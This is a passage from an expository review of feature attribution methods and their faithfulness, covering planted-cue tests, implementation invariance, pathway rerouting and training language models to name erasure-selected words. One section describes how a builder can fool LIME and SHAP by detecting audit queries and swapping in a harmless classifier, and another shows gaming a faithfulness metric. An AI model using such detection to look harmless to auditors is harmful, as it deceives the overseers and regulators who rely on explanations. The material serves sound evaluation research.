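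Attention did very badly in a similar test on text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The classifier was over 97% accurate, so it must have relied on the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention, averaged over 11 training runs. Classifiers that first select some words and then predict from those alone did much better, and nearly always selected articles. But when half of each review contained articles unrelated to the label, some of these classifiers selected those too.

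### Cues that nobody is looking for

In most of these experiments, the person reading the attribution knows what it ought to show, but an engineer checking a medical model usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the engineer's situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, adding a cue to one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to other images changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. In the comparison networks, adding the cue had this effect less than 10% of the time.

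They then compared each attribution with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity on which unrelated images score close to 0. The map is ideal only for networks that rely on the tag, so high similarity for any other network is a false alarm.

| Method | Hand X-rays: network relies on tag | Hand X-rays: network ignores tag | Dogs: network relies on tag | Dogs: network ignores tag |
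|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The left-hand column for each dataset looks less encouraging when compared with the column beside it. On the dog photographs, plain gradients resembled the ideal map more closely when the network ignored the tag than when it relied on it. Guided backpropagation, the method that hardly changed when researchers scrambled a network's weights, had the highest scores in every column. The tag is sharp and conspicuous, and these methods tend to highlight it whether or not the network relies on it. None of them reliably revealed a network's dependence on the blurred background.

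If the engineer doesn't know about the tag, she may look only at images without one. On those images, the maps of tag-reliant and ordinary networks differed for three of the four methods, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. But she has only one network, so she can't make that comparison, and nothing in its maps indicates a tag that isn't in the images.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. People who saw SmoothGrad maps of a classifier that relied on a planted cue gave it a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about such cues. With no explanation, the median was 4. The maps may have made people a little more cautious, but did not lead them to reject the classifier. The only group that rejected it had been warned and shown a different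 type of explanation, which scores named concepts instead of pixels.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations of networks that do and don't rely on a planted cue, but concludes that some methods may be able to reveal an unknown one. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) doesn't require anyone to recognise the cue by eye. It measures how much a classifier of images with accompanying text depends on each of the two, and flags inputs for which the balance is unusual. In one dataset, a planted mark in the image raised the image's average share from 39.6% to 74.9%. At one setting, the method caught 81% of planted text cues and wrongly flagged 4.4% of inputs in one dataset and 6.7% in another. The cue must be rare among the inputs used to define the usual balance, so a hospital tag on half of the X-rays would count as normal.

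### Networks with hand-set weights

There is always some doubt about what a trained network learned, and setting the weights by hand removes it. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, did this to build LSTMs that solve simple tasks on strings of symbols perfectly and by known steps. All five attribution methods tested on them produced wrong maps.

Zhang and colleagues used their colour-counting network to find out why methods fail. Integrated gradients failed with the usual black baseline and passed when the baseline matched the background of the images, which was almost black (20 on a scale from 0 to 255). LIME passed or failed depending on the software that divided the image into patches. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got the sign wrong. Many failures that people blame on a method may therefore come from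 its settings, though on an ordinary image nobody knows the correct baseline.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, turned this approach into a set of small tests, like those programmers run on parts of a program. Each test pairs artificial data with a network built to show one kind of behaviour. In one test, a feature cancels the effect of another, as when a fever drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. In another, a value of zero is important, as with a heart rate of 0. The tests also exposed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements an attribution method.

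Knowing every weight in a network doesn't determine how to divide credit among its inputs. Lee and colleagues provide correct scores for networks that compute a plain AND or a plain OR, but not for arbitrary logical formulas. For those, they use infidelity, which depends on which input changes are chosen.

### From planted cues to ordinary predictions

A method that fails to find a planted cue is flawed, at least for that kind of model and cue. Success is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues say their test can show that a method is unfaithful, but not that it is faithful in general.

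Planted cues are unusually easy to find. The tokens that Bastings and colleagues invented appeared nowhere in the original texts and determined the label completely. In an ordinary film review, a dozen words may each move the classifier's score a little, and several may be redundant. The researchers also knew how many tokens to look for, which nobody knows for a real review. The hit rate depends only on which tokens rank highest, so a method can score 1.00 even if the sizes of its attributions are meaningless.

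Their results show that a method that succeeds in one setting can do badly in another. On the LSTM, gradient times input found the single token every time in the longer film reviews, which are about ten times the length of the others. When the token counted only if another was also present, the hit rate on the same reviews fell to 0.35. The best method for BERT was one of the worst for the LSTM. BERT is much smaller than the language models that now write explanations of their own answers, so results on BERT are a weak basis for choosing a method for them.

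The most basic difference is that real evidence is mixed. Zhou and colleagues explored this by keeping each original label with probability r and flipping it otherwise. At r = 0.5, the bird is uninformative and all the credit belongs to the planted mark. As r rises, a network can use both, and no single division of the credit between them is correct. Shapley's rule still gives a lower bound on the mark's share. If a network is always right, and the bird alone would let it be right at most a fraction r of the time, the mark's share of the credit for the network's accuracy is at least 1.5 − r. At r = 0.8, this bound is 0.7.

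For watermarks, SHAP's attribution to the planted region fell as r rose, as expected. It showed no such trend for the other four kinds of alteration, even though SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values.

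## How attributions part from the model's internal computation

A planted cue can reveal which part of the input a model relies on, but not how the model uses it. Two models can have the same attribution and pass the same tests, yet compute their predictions differently.

### Two programs that read different words

Suppose the toy film classifier is a program that checks a review for "dull" first. If it finds the word, it returns 0.9 and stops. Otherwise it checks for "boring", and returns 0.9 if it finds that word and 0.2 if it doesn't. A second program checks for the two words in the opposite order. When a review contains both words, the first program never checks for "boring" and the second never checks for "dull". Yet the two programs return the same score for every review.

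Under either program, erasure gives each word 0 and Shapley values give each word 0.35. These methods use only the model's outputs, so they give the same attributions for any two models whose outputs never differ, a property called implementation invariance. Gradients and integrated gradients also have this property, as long as the two models also agree at the points between real inputs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list SmoothGrad as another example.

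Sundararajan and colleagues treat the property as a requirement. They argue that an attribution assigns credit for an output to the inputs, and that this definition doesn't mention the implementation. They also note that a network often has more parameters than it needs, so training can produce different weights for the same function depending on the random start, and they don't want the explanation to depend on that. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add that without the property, attributions might carry information about the model's architecture. Someone who wants to know how the model works might want that information.

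Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is not implementation invariant, so its scores can reveal differences between programs that compute the same function, as the toy classifier shows. To allow for words that are partly present, the program that checks "dull" first can compute a + (1 − a)b, so that "boring" counts only to the extent that "dull" is absent. The other program computes b + (1 − b)a. Both expressions equal a + b − ab. The table gives the scores for "dull" and "boring" when both are present. The LRP scores are calculated on the assumption that constants keep their own share of the relevance and that the two factors of a product get equal shares, as in AttnLRP.

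| What the program computes | Erasure | Shapley values | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + (1 − a)b, "dull" first | 0 and 0 | 0.35 and 0.35 | 0.7 and 0 |
| b + (1 − b)a, "boring" first | 0 and 0 | 0.35 and 0.35 | 0 and 0.7 |
| a + b − ab | 0 and 0 | 0.35 and 0.35 | 0.35 and 0.35 |
| 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | 0 and 0 | 0.35 and 0.35 | 0 and 0 |

For the first two programs, LRP assigns all the relevance to the word that the program used. For the last program, it assigns no relevance to either word, although the program used both, because the constant 1 absorbs all of it. An attribution can therefore depend on the implementation without describing it correctly.

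The same thing happens with path-dependent TreeSHAP, a popular, fast algorithm for decision trees that estimates Shapley values from the share of training data that went down each branch. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) constructs two trees that compute the same function of two features, and applies the algorithm to them. One splits on feature 2 first and the other on feature 1. Both first splits separate the training data about equally well, so a training algorithm could plausibly produce either tree.

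For at least 27% of the data, the ranking of the two features depends on which tree is explained. In that region, features 1 and 2 get attributions of −0.49 and −0.25 for the tree that splits on feature 2 first, and −0.29 and −0.45 for the other. The marginal Shapley values of features 1 and 2 are about −0.40 and −0.35 for both trees.

Both trees check both features for these inputs, so the difference between their TreeSHAP scores doesn't come from which features they check. For another 33% of the data, the tree that starts with feature 2 makes its prediction without checking feature 1, but TreeSHAP still gives feature 1 a score of about −0.2. A newer version of TreeSHAP estimates marginal Shapley values, which don't depend on the tree's structure.

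### When the difference matters

For many purposes, only a model's input-output behaviour matters. If a review were different, the two film programs' scores would change in the same way. If the programs decided on loans instead, an applicant would have the same chances under either one and could improve them in the same ways, so she would not need an attribution that distinguishes between them.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rest on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They report this assumption without endorsing it. It implies that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make identical predictions. The two film programs are a counterexample, because LRP would correctly identify the word each program used and therefore fail this test.

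The difference matters to an engineer who wants to repair or retrain the model, since the same change can affect two mechanisms differently. It also matters when an explanation describes the process. Suppose a language model explains its label by writing that it noticed "dull" and ignored the rest of the review. That would be true of one program and false of the other, and no implementation-invariant attribution could distinguish them. If it wrote instead that removing "dull" alone would not change the label, anyone could check this by running the model on the review without that word.

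### High insertion scores by another route

Behavioural tests of attributions have the same limitation, because they record only outputs. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Siyu Zhang and Kenneth McMillan examined whether, during an insertion test, an image classifier's score recovers through the same internal computation that produced the original prediction.

They began by searching directly for the map with the highest insertion score. For each image, their procedure fits five nested masks that keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image. Each mask can keep a pixel, remove it, or blend it with a plain colour. Without changing the network, the procedure adjusts the masks step by step to raise the network's score for the class it originally predicted, then averages them into one ranking of the pixels.

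On 3,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image dataset, the optimised maps had average insertion scores of 0.729 for the network VGG16 and 0.849 for ResNet50. The best scores among 11 existing methods were 0.487 and 0.566. The optimised maps would be by far the most faithful by this metric alone, but they looked like scattered fragments and had worse deletion scores than all 11 methods.

Zhang and McMillan then disabled the parts of the network that had supported the original prediction. They worked on the last block of feature detectors, which has 512 channels in VGG16 and 2,048 in ResNet50. A channel is a set of units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. Starting with the complete photograph, they set to zero whichever channel lowered the probability of the predicted class most, then the next, until the probability had fallen by at least half. They repeated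 the insertion test with those channels disabled and calculated

ρ = insertion score with the channels disabled / insertion score with the network intact

The ratio ρ is the share of the insertion score that remains after disabling the channels behind the original prediction. It was between about 0.33 and 0.46 for the existing methods. For the optimised maps it was 0.793 on VGG16 and 0.822 on ResNet50, so most of their score didn't depend on those channels. When the researchers disabled the same number of random channels in VGG16, about 99.5% of the score remained for every kind of map, so the low ratios of the existing methods can't be due simply to the number of disabled channels.

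Turning off the same channels cuts the complete photograph's score by at least half. The optimised fragments lost only about a fifth of their score, so they relied on those channels less than the photograph did. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting. The model assigns the altered image the right class, but it uses features that did little to support the original prediction. The gap between the optimised maps and the rest remained when they repeated the test on VGG16 with earlier layers and other stopping points.

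They also tried the procedure on a completely black image, requesting each of the 999 ImageNet classes that the network did not already predict for it. A mask can only blend black pixels with a fixed replacement colour, so any evidence for the requested class has to come from the pattern of the mask. Six networks, including one vision transformer, still predicted the requested class in 92.8% to 100% of trials.

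### What it costs to prevent rerouting

The proposed remedy, ClipGrad, restricts the search for the map. The search uses gradients, which show how to change each internal value to raise the score. If a change would move a value further from its value for the original photograph, ClipGrad sets that part of the gradient to zero. It doesn't alter the network's weights or how the network processes the image.

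The strict version blocks movement away from the original value in either direction. A looser version only prevents the search from activating units that were inactive for the original photograph. The table compares both with the unrestricted search and with FG-VCE, the existing method with the highest insertion scores in this test.

| Map | Insertion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | ρ, VGG16 | ρ, ResNet50 | Black image gets requested class, VGG16 | Same, ResNet50 |
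|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FG-VCE | 0.487 | 0.566 | 0.418 | 0.457 | not tested | not tested |
| Optimised, unrestricted | 0.729 | 0.849 | 0.793 | 0.822 | 94.7% | 97.1% |
| Optimised, strict ClipGrad | 0.512 | 0.590 | 0.360 | 0.422 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Optimised, looser ClipGrad | 0.566 | 0.626 | 0.423 | 0.458 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The strict version's insertion score is about 30% lower on each network, but still slightly better than FG-VCE's. Its deletion score improves from 0.185 to 0.117 on VGG16 and from 0.207 to 0.121 on ResNet50.

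Neither check is enough by itself. A third version of ClipGrad, which only prevents internal values from falling below their originals, had an ordinary ratio of 0.424 on VGG16 but produced the requested class from a black image 95.2% of the time. The ratio was less informative on the vision transformer, where the test disabled image patches instead of channels. It was 0.453 for the unrestricted search and 0.467 for AttnLRP, so it did not show that the unrestricted search was worse.

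These experiments show that the insertion metric permits this failure, but not that every attribution method has it. The existing methods don't search for a high insertion score, and their ratios give little sign of rerouting. Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that ρ has no threshold at which a map becomes unfaithful. Every partly restored image changes the network's internal values to some extent, and setting channels to zero can itself create unnatural internal states. Zhang and McMillan tested only image classifiers, and they didn't test activation patching, a technique that copies internal values from one run of a model into another and that other researchers have used to produce training labels.

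The result is most worrying for anyone who optimises explanations against a behavioural score, because an explanation that gets the same output by a different computation can score as well as one that matches the original.

### Changing the model to change its attributions

One can also alter the model and leave the attribution method unchanged. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) imagine a company that wants to use a racist classifier for bail or credit decisions. A regulator can run the classifier and will examine it with LIME or SHAP. The company wants the classifier to keep discriminating against real people but look harmless to the regulator.

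The attack relies on the fact that both methods run the classifier on altered records, which often look different from real ones. The company trains a detector to tell the two apart and then combines three parts:

- If the record looks real, the biased classifier makes the prediction.
- If the record looks altered, a harmless classifier makes it instead.
- The detector decides which of the two to use.

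Slack and colleagues tested this on records of criminal defendants (COMPAS), crime statistics for US communities, and German credit applications. For the first two datasets, the biased classifier used only race, and the harmless one used an invented feature unrelated to race. For German credit, the biased classifier used only gender, and the harmless one used the size of loan payments relative to income. The table shows how often the attack displaced race or gender as the top-ranked feature, and how often the combined classifier made the same prediction as the biased one on held-out records.

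| Dataset | LIME: attack succeeds | LIME: same prediction | SHAP: attack succeeds | SHAP: same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

The attack on LIME is very effective. For one defendant, it changed the coefficient for race from −0.42 to 0 and the coefficient for the invented feature from 0 to 0.42. The attack on SHAP is less convincing than its success rate suggests. On the communities data, the combined classifier gave a different prediction from the biased one in a quarter of cases. In those cases the detector must have classified a real record as altered, so the harmless classifier made the prediction, and it was correct for SHAP not to rank race first.

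SHAP was also harder to fool when the harmless classifier used two invented features, with success rates of 67% and 71% on the two datasets where the researchers tried this. They think completeness is responsible, because when no single feature stands out, the total credit has to be spread over several, including race.

LIME and SHAP can correctly describe how the combined classifier responds to altered records and still mislead the regulator if she assumes that it treats real records the same way. A much simpler check would have exposed the biased classifiers in these experiments. On COMPAS, the biased classifier predicted one class for every African-American defendant and the other for everyone else, which would be obvious from a table of real predictions by race. Subtler discrimination would be harder to find this way.

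### Defences and what they give up

One defence is to make the altered records more realistic. When Slack and colleagues used detectors that couldn't tell altered records from real ones, both LIME and SHAP ranked race first again. The attack on LIME worked well once the detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, passed about 0.8. SHAP's explanations began to change at about 0.45, but the attack needed a very accurate detector to hide race completely.

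Changing the explanation method's settings didn't weaken the attacks. The attack on LIME worked equally well when the researchers changed how quickly the weights fall with distance, as did the attack on SHAP when they used a somewhat larger or smaller set of replacement values. Switching methods helped more, because a classifier built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the same attack.

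A company can manipulate some attributions without a detector. In the earlier table, columns A and B always agree, and the model outputs A. If the company adds 5(A − B) to the model's output, predictions for real records stay the same because A − B is 0 for all of them. But the gradients for A and B change from 1 and 0 to 6 and −5. For a record with 1 in both columns, the marginal Shapley values change from 0.5 and 0 to 3 and −2.5.

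The conditional Shapley values stay at 0.25 each, because conditional draws use the model's output only on records that can occur. Changing the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs would therefore not affect these values if they were computed exactly. But a model that outputs A and a model that outputs B agree on every real record, so only their outputs on unrealistic inputs can show which column the model uses. In this example, a method that resists the manipulation therefore can't identify the column.

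Methods that read internal values can also mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg describe how Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to imitate another model's decisions while producing different explanations. More generally, Sarpong and Commey consider it well documented that manipulation can produce arbitrary attributions while barely changing the prediction. An attribution is therefore weaker evidence when the model's builder has a reason to influence it.

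### What one number per word leaves out

Even without manipulation, a list of input scores leaves out much of a model's computation, including how the inputs combine. For example, a classifier that needs both "dull" and "boring" to predict "negative" might have the score 0.2 + 0.7ab, where a and b are 1 if the corresponding word is present and 0 otherwise. Each word has a Shapley value of 0.35, the same as in a classifier that needs only one of the words and in one that adds 0.35 for each. Sarpong and Commey use a similar product of two features to show that integrated gradients with a zero baseline also split an interaction evenly.

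Jacovi and Goldberg trace this to another common assumption, that different parts of the input contribute independently. They say researchers have been right to question it. Methods that also score groups of words can distinguish the three classifiers, but they still score only parts of the input.

An attribution also leaves out intermediate concepts. For example, a classifier of film reviews might first determine whether each sentence is about the film or the cinema, then ignore complaints about the cinema. In "The seats were uncomfortable", the word "seats" matters because it shows that "uncomfortable" isn't a criticism of the film. An attribution might reasonably give "seats" a negative score for the class "negative", but the same score could arise if the classifier had learned to treat "seats" as praise. An engineer would want to know which is happening, since only the first classifier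 takes into account what the sentence is about.

Attributions also omit backup routes. In the program that looks for "dull" first, the check for "boring" does nothing when both words are present. If an engineer disables the check for "dull", the program finds "boring" and still returns 0.9, even though the check for "dull" produced the original prediction. Redundancy can therefore cause misleading results in experiments on a model's internal parts, just as it does when words are erased. The rerouting experiments are evidence that image classifiers have alternative routes to the same class, although Zhang and McMillan had to search for inputs that used them.

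### Applying SHAP to features inside the model

One response to these omissions is to score internal features instead of words. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested this on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, using the 32,768 features that a sparse autoencoder finds at its seventh layer. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from these features, then used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to a probe's output.

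To measure the features' actual effects, they steered GPT-2 by increasing one feature at a time and putting the altered values back into the model. They then recorded how the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word changed. They tested 116 features that were active reasonably often and that the linear probe used. Importance is the correlation between the absolute values of the features' scores and effects, and direction is the correlation between their signed values.

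| Method and probe | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Probe weights, linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| SHAP, small neural network | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated gradients, small neural network | 0.278 | −0.046 |

SHAP's correlations for importance were statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, but its correlations for direction were not. SHAP therefore gave some indication of which features had large effects, but did not reliably show whether increasing a feature would make the output more positive or more negative. The linear probe's weights did much better on direction.

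Part of this failure probably comes from averaging. For the linear probe, a feature's SHAP score in a sentence is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value there and its average in a background sample. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these signed scores over 2,000 sentences from the same dataset as the background. Values above and below the background average should nearly cancel, so the sign of the averaged score may depend largely on chance differences between the two samples. Steering always increases the feature, so the sign of the feature's weight is a more natural predictor of steering's effect.

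The results for individual sentences fit this explanation. Among features active in a sentence, SHAP scores for that sentence correlated weakly with the direction of the effect of removing a feature (0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network), while the averaged scores correlated negatively (−0.31 and −0.44).

The experiment also compares two systems. SHAP explained the probes, while steering measured the effect on GPT-2's own output. A probe can use information that is in GPT-2's internal values but has little influence on the model's next word. SHAP's scores could therefore be accurate for the probe and still predict the steering effects badly. For the linear probe, the scores are exact for the chosen background, so estimation error can't explain the weak correlation.

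The positive result for importance is fragile too. When the researchers repeated the analysis with ten random samples of 20 features, none of the individual correlations remained significant after correction. They also tested only one small model, one layer and one task.

SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed with each other much more than with the steering effects for the neural-network probe. The correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, while none of their correlations with the size of the effects exceeded 0.28. Someone who compared only the three attributions could easily have taken their agreement as confirmation that the methods had found the features that mattered to GPT-2.

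## Training a model to name the word that erasure picks

Nobody has a set of truly faithful explanations to train a language model on, so Doi and colleagues used erasure to make substitutes. For each text, they found the word whose removal most lowered the model's confidence in its own label, and trained the model to name that word.

A model trained to output an attribution also learns the attribution's mistakes, whereas a researcher who only checks explanations against the attribution can discount it when it looks wrong.

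### What has to hold for an attribution to be a good target

Training on attributions should produce faithful explanations if five assumptions hold:

1. The features are the right units. A model that has to name one word can't report that it relied on a phrase, on word order or on text that the attribution method didn't score.
2. Absence is meaningful to the model. When a placeholder replaces a word, the model should treat it as missing information and not as evidence for some class.
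3. The form of the explanation can express the cause. If a prediction depends on a combination of words, a one-word answer is incomplete whichever word it names.
4. The score answers the question that the explanation claims to answer. The word whose removal lowers the score most may not be the word the model used, as with the program that stops reading once it finds "dull".
5. The target still fits the model after training. Training changes the weights, so it can also change which words matter.

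In their work on Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness by two conditions that overlap with these. Agreement means that the attribution scores predict, within a chosen tolerance, what happens when the input changes. Validity means that the model's training covered such changes. Erasure has perfect agreement for single-word removals because its scores measure the effects of those removals, but its validity is doubtful for any model that wasn't trained on masked text.

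Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show that masking parts of an input can push a classifier's predictions towards one class. An image classifier correctly found a brain tumour in a scan, but switched to "healthy" when the researchers blacked out other parts of the image and left the tumour visible. They measured this bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class on masked and unmasked inputs. They also found it in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, when they replaced words in medical exam questions with a placeholder, and some of it remained after they fine-tuned the model on masked questions. The bias generally grows with the share of the input that is missing, so blanking out one word should bias the prediction less in a long text than in a short one.

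The toy film classifier is a case where the form of the explanation can't express the cause. In the review "The plot was dull and boring", erasure again gives 0 to the two decisive words. It also gives 0 to the other four, so "the" ties with "dull" for most important. A real network would rarely produce an exact tie, but a small accidental difference could decide the winner. If removing "plot" happened to lower the score by 0.01, the training target would be "plot".

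A sensible tie-breaking rule would avoid "plot", but no one-word target would flip the class. Removing only "dull" or only "boring" doesn't change it, and neither does replacing "dull" with "brilliant". A test that removes the named word will therefore count the explanation as unfaithful whichever word the model outputs. An accurate explanation would be that either "dull" or "boring" was enough, which takes more than one word to express.

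### How Doi and colleagues built the targets

Doi and colleagues used the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. They chose three classification tasks. In Sentiment140, the model classifies tweets as positive or negative, and in AGNews, it sorts headlines into four topics. In SNLI, it reads two sentences and answers "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether the first implies the second.

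They calculated the influence of each word w in a text x as

I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x with w replaced by [REDACTED])

where ŷ is the label that the model gave to the full text and p is the model's probability for that label. The word with the highest influence supplied the target in each of three explanation styles. For "I hate waking up early", the targets are "hate" in the attribution style, "I [REDACTED] waking up early" in the redaction style, and the edited text "I love waking up early" in the counterfactual style.

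Tulu-2 was shown the redacted text and asked for a one-word replacement, such as "love", that would make its second most probable label likely.

The choice of units matters for SNLI because only words in the first sentence can be targets. One example pairs "A fisherman using a cellphone on a boat" with "A fisherman is sleeping on his boat". The correct answer is "no", and "sleeping" looks like a large part of the reason, but the model can't learn to name it because it is in the second sentence.

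Each training example contained the text, the model's own label, a request for an explanation and the target explanation. Only the explanation counted towards the training loss, so nothing directly rewarded the model for changing its labels. Doi and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each task and style, on 50,000 of these examples plus 10,000 from Tulu-2's original instruction training to keep it from forgetting other skills. They trained control models on the correct labels for the task, without explanations. Their method teaches the model to imitate a fixed answer, whereas Admoni and colleagues use attributions to decide which of a model's explanations it should learn to prefer.

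Doi and colleagues adapted the test from one that Madsen and colleagues introduced in 2024 for self-explanations. The model labeled about 5,000 new texts and explained each label. The researchers then edited each text as the explanation indicated and had the model label it again in a new conversation, so that the earlier exchange couldn't influence the answer. The flip rate is the share of explanations whose edit changed the label. The researchers left out explanations that broke the instructions, for example by naming a word that wasn't in the text or by changing several words, because otherwise a model could score well by blanking out most of the text.

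The targets were first checked on 1,000 Sentiment140 texts. For the 7B model, the words chosen by erasure had a flip rate of 0.342, compared with 0.124 for the words the model originally named. For the 13B model, the rates were 0.304 and 0.134. The counterfactual targets also scored higher than the models' own edits, with 0.331 compared with 0.186 for the 7B model and 0.435 compared with 0.335 for the 13B model.

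### What changed after training

The table shows flip rates before and after training on explanations, with each model tested on the task and style it was trained on.

| Style and task | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, Sentiment140 | 0.120 | 0.300 | 0.140 | 0.255 |
| Attribution, SNLI | 0.199 | 0.457 | 0.177 | 0.299 |
| Attribution, AGNews | 0.248 | 0.199 | 0.185 | 0.281 |
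| Redaction, Sentiment140 | 0.102 | 0.271 | 0.110 | 0.204 |
| Redaction, SNLI | 0.244 | 0.355 | 0.317 | 0.306 |
| Redaction, AGNews | 0.237 | 0.323 | 0.149 | 0.265 |
| Counterfactual, Sentiment140 | 0.173 | 0.241 | 0.303 | 0.595 |
| Counterfactual, SNLI | 0.076 | 0.170 | 0.243 | 0.192 |
| Counterfactual, AGNews | 0.087 | 0.249 | 0.049 | 0.417 |

The flip rate rose in 15 of the 18 settings, often by a lot. Among the control models, it fell in 12 settings and never rose by more than 0.038, so extra training on the same kind of text can't explain the gains.

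These before-and-after comparisons are most reliable for the attribution style, where even the untrained models followed the instructions for more than 4,200 texts per task. In the redaction style, the untrained 7B model gave a valid answer for only 886 Sentiment140 texts, and the trained one for 4,706. The number of explanations that flipped the label rose from about 90 to about 1,275. This makes the model much more useful, but part of the gain comes from following instructions better. The flip rates of 0.102 and 0.271 also describe different sets of texts, and the 886 may have been unusually easy or unusually hard.

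The same problem affects two of the three settings that got worse, both with the 13B model on SNLI. Their rates before training are based on 685 redactions and 536 counterfactuals, and their rates after training on more than 4,800 of each. The third decline, for the 7B model on AGNews in the attribution style, is harder to dismiss because it is based on 4,528 answers before training and 4,980 after.

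In that setting, the classifier's accuracy on AGNews also fell, from 0.750 to 0.532. The 13B model's accuracy fell by the same amount in the attribution style, from 0.815 to 0.597, and accuracy on SNLI fell for both models in all three styles. The appendix lists these figures but reports no significant drop in accuracy regardless of style. That description fits Sentiment140, where accuracy rose in five of six cases, but not the attribution-trained models on AGNews.

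Accuracy fell by about 22 percentage points, so the model changed its label for at least that share of the headlines. The targets described the original model, and many of them may not describe the trained one. For this reason, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* that faithfulness labels can't be computed once and reused across training steps. The lower accuracy doesn't by itself make the explanations worse, because a model can explain a wrong label faithfully.

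### The target and the test use the same operation

Doi and colleagues chose each target by replacing a word with [REDACTED] and measuring the effect on the label. In the attribution and redaction styles, they also tested the trained model by replacing the word it named with [REDACTED] and checking whether the label changed. Better performance on this test shows that the model learned what redaction does to its labels, but not that redaction is a good measure of the model's reasons.

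Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, describe the general problem that one can define a method to search for the explanation that scores best on any given test, and can also define a test on which any given explanation method scores best. As one example, they prove that erasure is the best method for the single-word flip test, because it picks the word whose removal lowers the classifier's score most.

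This is strictly true only when there are two classes. Suppose a model gives the headline "Oracle shares fall" probabilities of 0.50 for business, 0.30 for technology and 0.20 for world news. Redacting "Oracle" changes them to 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and redacting "shares" changes them to 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15. Erasure picks "Oracle" because redacting it lowers the probability of business more, but only redacting "shares" changes the label. So the targets for AGNews and SNLI may sometimes miss a word that would have passed the test, but those for Sentiment140, which has two classes, shouldn't.

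A method that is optimal for one test can be mediocre on another. Zhou and Shah compared several methods on a sentiment classifier, scoring each by comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over removing and restoring different numbers of words, with higher scores being better. LIME scored 0.649, SHAP 0.578, integrated gradients 0.481 and erasure 0.469. A language model that learned to imitate erasure perfectly would therefore give answers that look worse than LIME's on this measure.

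Zhou and Shah don't think that optimising for a test is cheating. They searched directly for the word rankings with the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which raised the score to 0.720. These rankings also did well on other metrics on average and were competitive on tests with known answers. Zhou and Shah found no strong evidence that the rankings depended on quirks of the model. This result is more reassuring than the image experiments, where optimised maps scored well through a different internal route, though a ranking of whole words leaves much less room for that than a mask over pixels does.

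Training on erasure is defensible if the goal is to find the word whose redaction would most affect the label. Erasure identifies that word correctly, and a model that learns to predict it has learned something true about its own behaviour. The prediction isn't trivial, because the model has to name the word without trying the redactions. However, the prompt for Sentiment140 asks for the most important word for determining the sentiment, "such that without this word the sentiment cannot be determined". That is a stronger claim than the formula supports, and most readers would probably take the answer to mean even more.

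A flip rate can also rise without any change in the explanations. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with a detector like the one that hid biased classifiers from LIME and SHAP. The system passed complete texts to the original classifier, but when the explanation had been cut out of a text, it gave the original label a probability of 0. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89, while the predictions and explanations for ordinary reviews stayed the same. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than LIME's 0.38 on the unmodified classifier.

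The flip rate depends both on which words the model names and on how it reacts when they are missing. Training could have affected either, even though nobody built a detector into Tulu-2 and its training didn't reward flips directly. The rate can change a lot without any training on explanations. After the 7B control model learned the correct AGNews labels, its flip rate in the attribution style fell from 0.248 to 0.127, perhaps because removing one word is less likely to change a better classifier's prediction.

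A test could separate the two effects by having the trained model choose the words and the original model label the redacted texts. If the flip rate on Sentiment140 stayed near 0.300, the gain would come from a better choice of words. Doi and colleagues don't report such a test.

### Why most of the targets fail

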